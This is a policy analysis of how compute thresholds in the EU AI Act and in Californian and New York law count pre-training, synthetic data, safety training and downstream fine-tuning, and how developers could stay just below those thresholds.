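A developer can also gain time if its duties begin only when it crosses the threshold. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips reaches 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks. Under such a rule, the developer could finish most of its training before it had to tell anyone or secure the model against theft. Europe avoids most of this delay by requiring notice once the provider learns that it will cross the threshold.

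The regulator will receive some notices about models that never reach the threshold, because training runs fail and budgets change. Developers also have to reveal plans that they would rather keep from competitors, so the regulator needs to be able to keep those plans confidential.

If a duty depends on what a developer foresees, the developer has a reason to avoid forecasting. When its managers approve a long training run in two stages, there is no written forecast that the run will cross the threshold until the second approval. A regulator can counter this by checking reserved computing capacity as well as written plans. A developer that has reserved 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days has enough capacity for about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation. It would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen crossing the threshold, unless it could show that other work shared the chips.

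Early notice doesn't help with a developer that actually stops at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. To cover that case, a legislator could require a short notice, and no other duties, at a lower figure such as 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Some developers would stay under the lower figure to avoid the form, but avoiding a form is little reason to give up much performance. The regulator would learn which models finish just under the designation threshold, which it otherwise has no routine way of knowing. It would also have to read notices from smaller developers whose models pose little risk.

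### Duties that rise in steps

Like the step at designation for banks, a single AI threshold imposes none of the duties below it and all of them above it. A hypothetical developer illustrates what smaller steps would change. The full set of duties would cost it €10 million, and each 1% cut to its planned compute would cost it €0.2 million because the model would be weaker.

With one threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the developer saves money by cutting any plan of less than 2 × 10^25 down to the threshold. If the duties instead came in four equal parts, at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, avoiding each part would save only €2.5 million, so a cut would pay only if it were smaller than 12.5%. It would still pay to trim a plan of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^25, but not one above about 1.14 × 10^25. The ranges above the other three thresholds would be similarly narrow. Real costs won't be this regular, but smaller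 steps narrow the range of plans worth cutting for any developer that finds deeper cuts more expensive.

Smaller steps spread the gaming over more thresholds, as they do with banks. They also change how much protection the law gives. In the example, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP carries half of the duties instead of all of them, just as a bank at the bottom of an old band would get a lower surcharge. A legislator could avoid this by keeping the heavy duties at 10^25 and adding light ones below it, but then the step at 10^25 would shrink only by the cost of complying with the lighter duties.

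Duties are also harder to divide than capital requirements. A regulator can set a surcharge of 1.3%, but a duty to report incidents either applies or doesn't. The regulator would have to add whole duties at successive thresholds, perhaps starting with notification, then documentation and safety tests, then protection against theft, and finally outside audits. The order matters because a developer just below the threshold for theft protection could leave a fairly capable model easy to steal.

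The steps can't be very narrow either. Europe allows a 30% tolerance in compute estimates, so the true figure behind a reported 10^25 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25. The top of that range is almost twice the bottom. If thresholds were closer together than that, a developer could choose its duties by choosing its estimation method. Bands of 20 points can work for American banks because the banks can calculate their scores to the nearest point. Compute thresholds that double each time are about as close together as the present tolerance allows.

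### Designation below the threshold

The Commission's power to designate a model under the threshold makes staying just below less valuable, because the developer may end up with the duties anyway. If D is the cost of the duties, c the cost of the cut and p the chance of designation anyway, a cut pays when

(1 − p) × D > c

Cutting a planned training run from 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP to the threshold would cost the hypothetical developer about €1 million and save it €10 million if it avoided designation. The cut is profitable unless the chance of designation is above roughly 90%. Cutting a plan of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would cost €4 million, so a chance above 60% would deter it. The designation power is therefore least effective against the smallest cuts, which leave the model almost unchanged.

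An override works better with smaller steps. If crossing the line at 10^25 costs only €2.5 million, a little over a 60% chance of an override is enough to stop the developer from trimming its plan of 1.05 × 10^25. Designation may also be more unpleasant than this calculation assumes, because it brings public attention and a dispute with the regulator. Fear of an override may also be why banks just above a threshold cut less than those just below one.

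To make the threat credible, the Commission has to know about models it has no duty to examine, which is another reason for a notice at a lower figure. It also has to defend each decision with evidence about capabilities that a provider can contest. Companies that never tried to avoid the threshold would bear some of the burden too, since a developer at 6 × 10^24 FLOP could no longer be sure from its own compute records that it has no extra duties.

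Developers would try to avoid the Commission's attention as well as the compute threshold. They might publish fewer test results for models near the threshold, or limit the number of business users, which is one of the criteria for individual designation. They would also watch for patterns in the Commission's decisions. If the Commission announced that it reviews every model above 8 × 10^24 FLOP, developers would begin keeping models just below that figure. Without an announced margin, they would have to guess how close to the threshold they could safely go.

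## Deciding what counts as training compute

A developer can stay under a threshold without delaying or shrinking any of its work if enough of that work falls outside the count. The rule's drafters therefore have to decide which computation counts toward a model's total. For example, a developer might plan the following work, measured in units of 10^24 FLOP, so that the European threshold is 10.

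| Activity | Compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Generating synthetic data, which a model writes for use in training | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good attempts at tasks | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests | 0.4 | 10.1 |
| An earlier training run that the developer abandoned | 2.0 | 12.1 |

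The figures are invented, but most of the proportions are realistic. Generating synthetic data takes 21% of the pre-training budget here. Epoch AI reports about 25% for Microsoft's phi-4, which it calls a relatively extreme case. If the count stops after reinforcement learning, the model stays outside the European class, but adding safety training, the smallest item, takes it over the threshold.

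### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act leaves most of these choices open. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, describes cumulative compute as covering activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission declined to write a complete list of what counts because training methods change too quickly. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates the parameters. The Commission also gives examples of compute that providers may leave out.

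The table applies this to each activity. "Probably" marks an inference from the general rule, because the Commission doesn't name that activity.

| Activity | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | It updates the parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes | It contributes to capabilities |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Providers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
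| Reinforcement learning | Probably | It updates the parameters |
| Training a reward model | No | The Commission exempts the training of auxiliary models |
| Running a reward model to score answers | Probably | The exemption mentions only training |
| Safety training | Probably | It updates the parameters |
| Safety tests and simulated attacks | No, if purely diagnostic | They don't improve the model |
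| Abandoned run | Probably not, if the developer reuses nothing from it | Only the staff learn from it |
| Small experiments | No, if they are exploratory | Only the staff learn from them |
| Merged models | Yes | The compute behind the combined parameters counts |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | The Commission exempts it by name |
| Answering users' requests | Probably not | It happens after deployment |

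Training a teacher model for distillation is also exempt. The Commission uses a narrower count for its 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose, including only compute that directly updates the parameters.

Under the rule for private synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The same reasoning should cover the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning, including the failed ones. Making these attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

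Abandoned runs are harder to classify. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn, for example in exploratory research that leads to a more efficient method. If a developer abandons a run after 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and starts again from scratch, that compute is probably exempt. If it resumes from a saved copy of the abandoned model, the compute used to produce that copy counts, because the copy's parameters go into the new model.

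A developer might also train five versions of a model and release the best. The Commission requires providers to count discarded samples because generating them was necessary to find the good ones, and the same reasoning could apply to the four discarded models. But one could also call them experiments that only taught the staff something. The guidelines don't settle the question, and counting the discarded models could make the developer's total several times larger.

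With merged models, the difficulty is to avoid counting shared compute twice. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, trains two copies on different subjects with 2.0 × 10^24 each, and averages their parameters. Adding the two models' totals gives 17 × 10^24, which counts the base twice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting each piece of work once, which gives 10.5 × 10^24. But if the developer instead combined the two copies as parts of a mixture-of-experts model, they would count only the copy with the highest total. Here the copies are equal, so the total would be 8.5 × 10^24. They concede that developers could hide compute this way, although they know of no evidence that anyone would gain from it. The Commission's wording doesn't allow developers to count only the highest total.

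The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. A provider unsure whether to count an item may be able to discuss it with the Commission's AI Office first. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has mostly relied on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks aren't enough.

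The Commission doesn't appear to have amended the counting rule since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from the end of July, lists changes that the EU's Digital Omnibus made to the AI Act, and none concerns compute. The summary describes the 10^23 FLOP test from 2025, so the 2026 date it gives for the guidelines probably doesn't indicate a new edition.

### Seven principles for a counting rule

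Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting the cost and compute of AI development, without tying them to any particular law.

| Principle | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on the project | Closing loopholes |
| Leave out what others spent on open resources that the developer got for free | Practicality |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Not discouraging safety work |
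| Accept reasonable estimates | Practicality |
| Require itemised reports that an auditor can check | Accountability |
| Set independent thresholds for cost and compute | Closing loopholes |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Keeping up with the technology |

The first principle goes well beyond the Commission's rule. It covers teacher models, data preparation and model versions that the developer trained but discarded. Casper and colleagues also count multiplications by zero, which are common in some training methods, because the chips still carry them out. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave out discarded versions and repeated calculations.

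The second principle has its own loophole. A developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again as an open resource and count only the rest of the training. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before development began. They also treat companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer, so that a partner can't publish the half-trained model instead.

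Itemised reports make the other principles workable. A developer that leaves something out or relies on an estimate would have to explain why, and an auditor could check the explanation.

Erben and colleagues propose a much narrower count, limited to computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Reinforcement learning counts, but generating ordinary synthetic data doesn't, because another developer could train a different model on that data just as well. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the recital, which names synthetic data generation.

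The choice of rule changes the total for the developer's five activities as follows.

| Rule | Synthetic data | Safety training | Abandoned run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | In | Out | In | 11.7 |
| European Commission | In | In | Out | 10.1 |
| European Commission, with a safety exemption added | In | Out | Out | 9.7 |
| Erben and colleagues | Out | In | Out | 8.6 |

Erben and colleagues would also let providers leave small operations untracked if together they use less than 20% of total training compute. Reinforcement learning and safety training make up 18.6% of the 8.6, so the developer might declare only 7.0. They argue that this margin hardly matters because thresholds are usually ten times apart, and they would let the regulator ask for any item. That is reasonable for a model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but a developer close to the threshold would have an incentive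 to put as much as possible into the untracked 20%.

A broad count is harder to game but also harder to audit. Under Casper and colleagues' rule, an auditor would have to decide which of a company's earlier runs belong to which model, and they accept that some cases will remain ambiguous. A narrow count is simple to check, but it will miss more compute as developers rely more on methods it leaves out. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developers used models to generate whole training environments, including the tools, tasks and marking criteria.

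The Commission's rule is a reasonable compromise between the two, but it should define more clearly which abandoned runs count. One option is to exempt a run only if none of its parameters or data went into the released model and the developer didn't train it as one of several candidates for release.

### Whether safety training should count

Casper and colleagues want to close loopholes, which means counting as much compute as possible, but they also want to avoid discouraging safety work, and that requires leaving some compute out.

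In the Commission's version of the example, the developer is 0.1 over the threshold. It could avoid designation by cutting its safety training by a quarter or its pre-training by about 1.4%. It will probably choose whichever cut hurts its business less. Pre-training makes the model more capable, which customers pay for, while safety training makes the model refuse some of their requests. Counting safety training toward the threshold therefore gives the developer a reason to cut it.

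Exempting safety training creates the opposite problem, because developers would put other work under that label. Training a model on people's preferences, for example, can make it both more useful and more likely to refuse a dangerous request. Erben and colleagues warn against an exemption because the two effects are often hard to separate and because safety techniques can improve capabilities. Casper and colleagues also recognise this risk, and would exempt an activity only if the developer could show, in a form an auditor can check, that it reduces risk without improving capabilities.

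Casper and colleagues would exempt work such as filtering images of child abuse out of training data, testing a model for national security risks, and training it to refuse criminal requests. The Commission already exempts testing, and its general rule probably leaves out this kind of filtering because it adds nothing to the model's capabilities. Of these three examples, they disagree only about the refusal training.

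Such training also seems to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that for Meta's Llama 3 405B, all the training on example conversations took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The estimate is rough because it relies on an assumed batch size, and safety was only one purpose of that training. For Tülu 405B, a model from AllenAI, they estimate that one round of preference training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. In the invented example, safety training takes almost 6% as much compute as pre-training, which is probably too high for models like these.

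If safety training really adds only around 1% to training compute, counting it affects only developers already within about 1% of the threshold. An unlimited exemption would be open to any developer that could label its reinforcement learning as safety work. The case for counting safety training is therefore stronger than the case for exempting it, at least for work done before release. It could weaken if developers start to use much more compute on safety, as they have with reasoning.

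The case for an exemption is stronger after release. A developer whose model has used 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP may need to fix a newly discovered weakness, and the risk of designation shouldn't discourage it from doing so. A legislator could exempt safety training up to a fixed share of total training compute, such as 1%, which would protect these fixes and limit how much other work a developer could hide among them.

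### Why excluded work grows

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks moved loans and securities into separate vehicles, for which the rules required them to hold little or no capital. When investors stopped funding these vehicles in 2007, several banks took the assets back, so the risk had never left them. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson on the general problem: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes."

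An AI developer near a threshold has a similar reason to move work out of the training compute count, as long as it would lose less from the drop in quality than from the duties.

Publishing synthetic data is one way to do this. The Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, even if the developer generated the data itself. If the developer in the example put its synthetic data online, its total would fall from 10.1 to 8.6 with no change to the model. Rivals could then use the data, so some developers would rather accept the duties than publish. The six-month rule that Casper and colleagues suggest for recently released resources would close most of this loophole.

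Reward models may be more attractive because the developer gives up nothing. Moving 0.5 from pre-training to training a better reward model would lower the total to 9.6, and the released model might not be weaker. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models with part of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers will therefore spend more on reward models whatever the law says, so a regulator can't infer from rising spending that they are gaming the threshold.

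The exemption for lessons learnt by people depends on how a developer describes its work. Staff may record a run as exploratory and later use its parameters or data, so an auditor would need to trace what went into the final model rather than rely on the run's label. Tests raise a similar problem if a developer uses the results to choose training examples, because the tests are then no longer purely diagnostic.

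Some exclusions are nearly harmless. To save memory, developers can discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. The repeated work adds nothing to the model, so developers have no reason to do more of it than saving memory requires. But a developer that starts from its chips' total output has to subtract an estimate of the repeated work, and could overstate that estimate.

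A regulator can close these gaps as they appear, and the Commission warns that its list of exemptions may change. But frequent changes make planning harder for honest developers. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that plans a model around a method whose compute isn't counted, then finds that the definition has changed before release. A regulator could avoid this by applying each change only to training runs that start after the change is announced, but developers would then have an incentive to start runs early.

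### Compute spent when the model answers

Developers can also replace some training compute with inference compute, as noted earlier. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. If it makes N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^N

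which is about 89% for ten attempts. This helps only if someone can recognise the correct answer. For a computer program, that may be as easy as running it, but an essay has no such test. Repeated attempts at the same problem are also rarely independent, and a model that can't solve it at all will fail every time.

Whether this reduces the developer's total computation depends on how many answers the model gives. Producing one token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, so a dense model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Making ten attempts at each answer instead of one would add 7.2 × 10^15 FLOP. If the developer had saved 2 × 10^24 FLOP in training, the extra computation would exceed the saving after about 280 million answers.

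A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, but a company that sells a few expensive answers, or uses the model only for its own research, might never reach it. A criminal who needs only one dangerous answer and can pay for ten attempts wouldn't reach it either. The substitution therefore costs least in some of the cases that worry regulators most.

Erben and colleagues consider this compute outside the scope of a threshold for developers, because the companies and people using a model decide how much of it to use on each answer. They would count it when it becomes part of training. If a developer collects a model's best answers and trains on them, it has generated private synthetic data, and the compute used to do so also counts under the Commission's rule.

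Read literally, the Commission's rule would require a provider that trains on its own customer conversations to count the compute it used to answer those customers. The Commission probably did not intend this, since the provider would have used that compute anyway.

Adding all answer-time compute to the training total would not work, because the regulator couldn't know the figure before release and it would measure popularity more than capability. A model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the European threshold after about 3.75 billion answers of the size above, without becoming any more capable.

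Capability tests deal better with the substitution of inference compute for training compute. Epoch AI points out that a model's capabilities depend partly on the compute used for each answer, so a test result means little without that figure. To designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, the Commission would have to test it with as much compute per answer as a determined user could afford, which may be far more than ordinary customers get.

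## Counting fine-tuning and later changes to a model

A model's compute total can keep rising after release. Developers correct faults and add skills, and other companies adapt models they have licensed or downloaded. Much of this work is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning uses the same operations as pre-training and differs only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect. A counting rule therefore can't easily separate the two by their arithmetic. European and American legislators have focused mainly on who does the later training.

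### Why later training matters more than it did

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, training after pre-training took at most a tenth of a model's training compute. Reasoning training has since raised that share. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reasoning training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, because it put more effort into later training and less into pre-training. OpenAI hasn't published either total, so this is an inference.

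The more compute later training adds relative to pre-training, the more models it can push over the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it adds 1% to pre-training compute, it matters only for models pre-trained with between 9.9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If it adds a fifth, the range starts at 8.3 × 10^24, and if it adds a third, at 7.5 × 10^24.

### The developer's own later training

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider, or by someone acting on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the original provider's later work never creates a new model.

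Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it with 2.9 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, so the model enters the systemic-risk class. It passes the threshold about a third of the way through the extra training, but the two-week period for notifying the Commission starts when the developer learns that the model will pass it, usually when the developer approves the training plan. Selling the new version under a new name does not reset the count, because it comes from the same pre-training run.

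The lifecycle rule can also work in a developer's favour. Providers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that deadline to each model throughout its lifecycle. A developer that keeps extending an old model therefore seems to have longer to comply than a competitor that pre-trained a new one in 2026. This gives developers a reason to build on old pre-training runs until the deadline passes.

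Later training can also reopen a decision. If the Commission has accepted a provider's argument that its model doesn't belong in the class, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. Extensive reasoning training could well be such a change.

The guidelines are less clear about a developer that turns one base model into several products. Suppose the base took 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer gives one copy 1.8 × 10^24 of training in medicine and another copy 1.8 × 10^24 in programming. Each version has used 8.8 × 10^24, but if both are stages of the same model, the total is 1.06 × 10^25. Counting each version separately makes more sense, because neither contains the other's training. A combined total would also produce odd results for a developer that fine-tunes its model separately for thousands of customers. The developer couldn't easily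 exploit separate counts, because if it merged the copies, the Commission's rule on merged models would count both sets of training.

### When another firm does the later training

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company then takes on a provider's duties, but its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is presumed to be in it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and manage the risks.

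Now suppose a different firm adds the 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 32% of the original 9.0 × 10^24, just under the one-third limit of 3.0 × 10^24, so the firm doesn't become a provider and has nothing to notify. The original developer's model remains at 9.0 × 10^24. The modified model has used more than 10^25 FLOP in all, but probably nobody has to report it.

| Who adds the compute | Amount added (10^24 FLOP) | Total (10^24 FLOP) | Result under the guidelines |
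|---|---|---|---|
| The original developer | 2.9 | 11.9 | In the class; the developer must notify |
| Another firm that knows the original figure | 2.9 | 11.9 | No new provider, so probably nobody notifies |
| Another firm that knows the original figure | 3.1 | 12.1 | The modifier becomes a provider, and the total puts the model in the class |
| Another firm that can't know or estimate the original figure | 2.9 | 11.9 | The modifier becomes a provider but can't work out the total |

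The result in the third row depends on another rule in the guidelines. The Commission wants a developer that starts from existing parameters to count the compute that went into them. The modifier's total is therefore 1.21 × 10^25, though it used only about a quarter of that compute itself. Increasing the extra training from 2.9 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^24 would take the modifier from no duties to the full set.

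The Commission could still act in the second case. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the Commission could decide that the smaller modification changed the model significantly. It could also try to designate the model individually, but it would first have to settle who the provider was. The Commission's General FAQ makes either step harder to defend, because it states that modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

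With a single modifier, this gap is fairly narrow, because an addition of up to a third can take a model past 10^25 only if the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24, so another firm could add 2.6 × 10^24 and reach 1.05 × 10^25 without becoming a provider.

The fourth row covers a modifier that can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it isn't. For the model in the example, the limit is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 90 times lower than for a firm that knows the original compute.

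These fallback figures are about the lowest that the one-third rule could normally produce, so a modifier almost always does better with an estimate. The higher its estimate of the original compute, the more it may add without becoming a provider. A modifier that adds 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP becomes a provider if it estimates the original at 8.6 × 10^24, but not if it estimates 8.8 × 10^24. The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%, so both could be made in good faith.

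For a model outside the class, the one-third rule also uses the narrower count, which includes only compute that directly updates the parameters. If 1.0 × 10^24 of the original 9.0 × 10^24 went into synthetic data, the limit would fall to 2.7 × 10^24, and the same modification would make the firm a provider. A modifier therefore needs to know how much compute the developer used and what it was used for.

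### Why the limit grows with the model

The Commission's AI Office first considered a much lower limit. Under its proposals, a firm would have been presumed to be a provider if it used more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model, according to *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an explanatory page on artificialintelligenceact.eu. That is about a thousandth of the limit that now applies to a model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

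The Commission says it changed to a relative limit because training a model on a given amount of new data takes more compute if the model has more parameters. Under a fixed limit, the same modification would therefore count as minor for a small model and major for a large one, which could discourage firms from modifying large models.

But a relative limit gives modifiers the most room on the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and a third of that is about 1.5 × 10^26. A firm with access to the model could add 15 times the compute that puts a new model in the European class and still not meet the criterion for becoming a provider.

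California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would itself have been a covered model. That is about 6.5% of the compute used to train Grok-3. A drafter could instead set the threshold at a third of the original model's compute or a fixed amount such as 10^25 FLOP, whichever is lower. This would leave the one-third rule unchanged for anyone modifying smaller models.

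### Chains of small modifications

Several firms modifying a model in turn can add much more compute than one firm can. Suppose a model starts at 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and each firm adds just under a third before passing it on. The total depends on which model's compute each firm uses to calculate that third. The Commission refers to "the original model" without explaining which one that is in a chain.

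| Firms that have modified the model | Total if each firm compares with the version it received (10^24 FLOP) | Total if each firm compares with the first model (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 11.7 |

The total passes 10^25 with the third firm on one reading and the fourth on the other, and none of the firms becomes a provider. This can happen without any plan to avoid the law. Companies often download a published model, improve it and publish the result, which another company then builds on. A deliberate chain would be harder to arrange, because each firm needs a real reason to do its part. It would not take long, though, since the first addition in the table would take about four days on 10,000 H100 chips.

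The same firm could also modify a model twice. If it adds 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP to the 9.0 × 10^24 model in March and again in September, each addition is 22% of the original and the two together are 44%. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission doesn't state whether separate modifications are counted together. It advises modifiers to keep a running total, since the Act counts compute cumulatively and treats responsibility as lasting for the model's whole lifecycle. Keeping a running total is safer for the firm, and it is also the better rule, because any modifier could otherwise stay under the threshold by dividing its training into parts.

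Adding up the work of unrelated firms is much harder, because the last one may not know what the others did. A drafter could require every company that publishes a modified model to state how much compute it added, so that later firms could calculate the total. A firm would become the provider if its own addition took the total past 10^25. Without a minimum, though, a student who added a trivial amount to a model at 9.9999 × 10^24 could take on the duties of a large laboratory. Applying the rule only to firms that add at least, say, 10% of the total so far would prevent this, but it would also exempt firms that make smaller additions.

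### Affiliates, contractors and new names

A developer near the threshold has a reason to have another firm do the training, because that training is counted differently from the developer's own. Hiring a contractor doesn't change the count, since the Commission treats work done on the provider's behalf as the provider's own, and a company that has a model developed for it and puts it on the market is the provider. If a contractor adds the 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is still 1.19 × 10^25.

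The treatment of affiliates is less certain, because the Commission defines a downstream actor as one that is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. A sister company is a separate legal person and might claim that it chose to modify the model for its own customers. The Commission decides such cases individually and says control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. It gives the example of fine-tuning through an interface, where a customer supplies the data but the developer may run the training and keep the parameters.

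An investigator could also ask who paid for the chips, who approved the training, and whether the plan existed before the model moved to the affiliate. A simpler rule would treat companies under common control as one developer, as Casper and colleagues do for companies that formally collaborate on a model. This would burden groups whose companies really do work separately, since they would have to share compute records.

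Lawyers disagree about how the rules treat a company that stays under one third but sells the modified model under its own name. The law firm Orrick reads the guidelines, together with the EU's general handbook on product rules, as making a firm responsible if it puts the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats a company that fine-tunes a model modestly and offers the product under its own brand as the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished product, but not of the model inside it.

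The two readings may be compatible if Orrick means a firm that sells the model itself. But many companies do both, and the difference could decide the worked example. If the firm that added 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP becomes a provider because it used its own name, the model is probably in the class because its total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP. If the name doesn't matter, nobody has to notify. The risk is the same either way. The legal scholar Hacker calls the legal implications of modifying these models highly uncertain, and the guidelines haven't resolved this point.

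The guidelines don't directly state who is responsible for the ordinary duties when a modification stays under one third. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and limits on fine-tuning into their licences. A developer that publishes its model under an open-source licence has much less freedom to do this, because restricting modification can disqualify it from the Act's exemptions for open-source models. It may add proportionate restrictions aimed at serious risks, but a general duty to report every modification might go too far.

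### Later training in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) counts the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications together with the original training run. In a version of the European example ten times larger, a developer that trains a model with 9.0 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2.9 × 10^25 has a frontier model, because the total is 1.19 × 10^26. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

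California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. A company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. If a firm adds 2.9 × 10^25 operations to another company's 9.0 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, but neither company has used that much itself. The same seems to be true when the second firm is an affiliate of the first, because the Act combines affiliates' revenue but doesn't mention combining their compute.

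New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a definition that gave the 10^26 figure but didn't mention fine-tuning. Amendments in 2026 brought the act's definitions close to California's, so the count should work in much the same way.

| Question | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer's own later training count? | Yes, for the model's whole lifecycle | Yes |
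| When does another firm take on duties for a modified model? | Usually above a third of the original compute | When it has itself used more than 10^26 operations |
| Can a regulator designate a modified model that falls below the line? | Yes | Not under the compute definition |

California's approach is easier to apply, because a firm that modifies a model needs to know only its own compute, but it leaves a wider gap. A firm could take another developer's published model from 9.0 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 operations without becoming a frontier developer. In Europe, an addition of that size would be three times the limit.

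### How much a small modification can change

Most modifiers do nothing that a regulator needs to know about. A hospital that adapts a model to its own reports, or a company that trains one on its product catalogue, uses a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original. If each of them had to evaluate the whole model for systemic risks, the evaluation would cost far more than the fine-tuning, and the regulator would have thousands of notices to read. The Commission wants the great majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive burdens. It concedes in its guidelines that few modifications currently reach one third of the original compute, and says the rule is meant to prepare for larger ones.

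Older evidence on fine-tuning supports this approach. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the initial training compute. They accept the common view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts general abilities instead of adding to them.

They recommend a lower cutoff than the Commission's, however, with the United States counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. In the worked example, the extra 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP would then count, whoever added it. But for a developer's own work, a 15% cutoff would be weaker than the European rule, because a developer could bring a model from 9.0 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP with a 14% addition that would not count. The 15% cutoff is better suited to modifications by other firms.

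Fine-tuning has much larger effects on narrow skills. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned models with the models they came from, and conclude that fine-tuning can have a significant impact, particularly on narrow tasks. One of the families, Google's Minerva, received extra training in mathematics. In all three, the fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute. An average over many skills would hide much of this effect, yet a single skill, such as finding weaknesses in software, could make a model dangerous.

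Reasoning training has made even the average a poor guide, as R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics show. DeepSeek trained its own model this way, but another company could apply the same method to a published model and stay well under one third, and also under 5% of California's limit for modifiers. The 14.4% figure comes from research published in early 2025, based on experiments that largely predate these methods.

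Removing a safeguard probably takes less compute still. If one round of preference training for Tülu 405B took only about a hundred-thousandth of the original compute, training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests is unlikely to take much more. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that modifiers who improve a model's capabilities or compromise its safety features can make rules for the original developers ineffective. It discusses placing duties directly on modifiers as one possible remedy.

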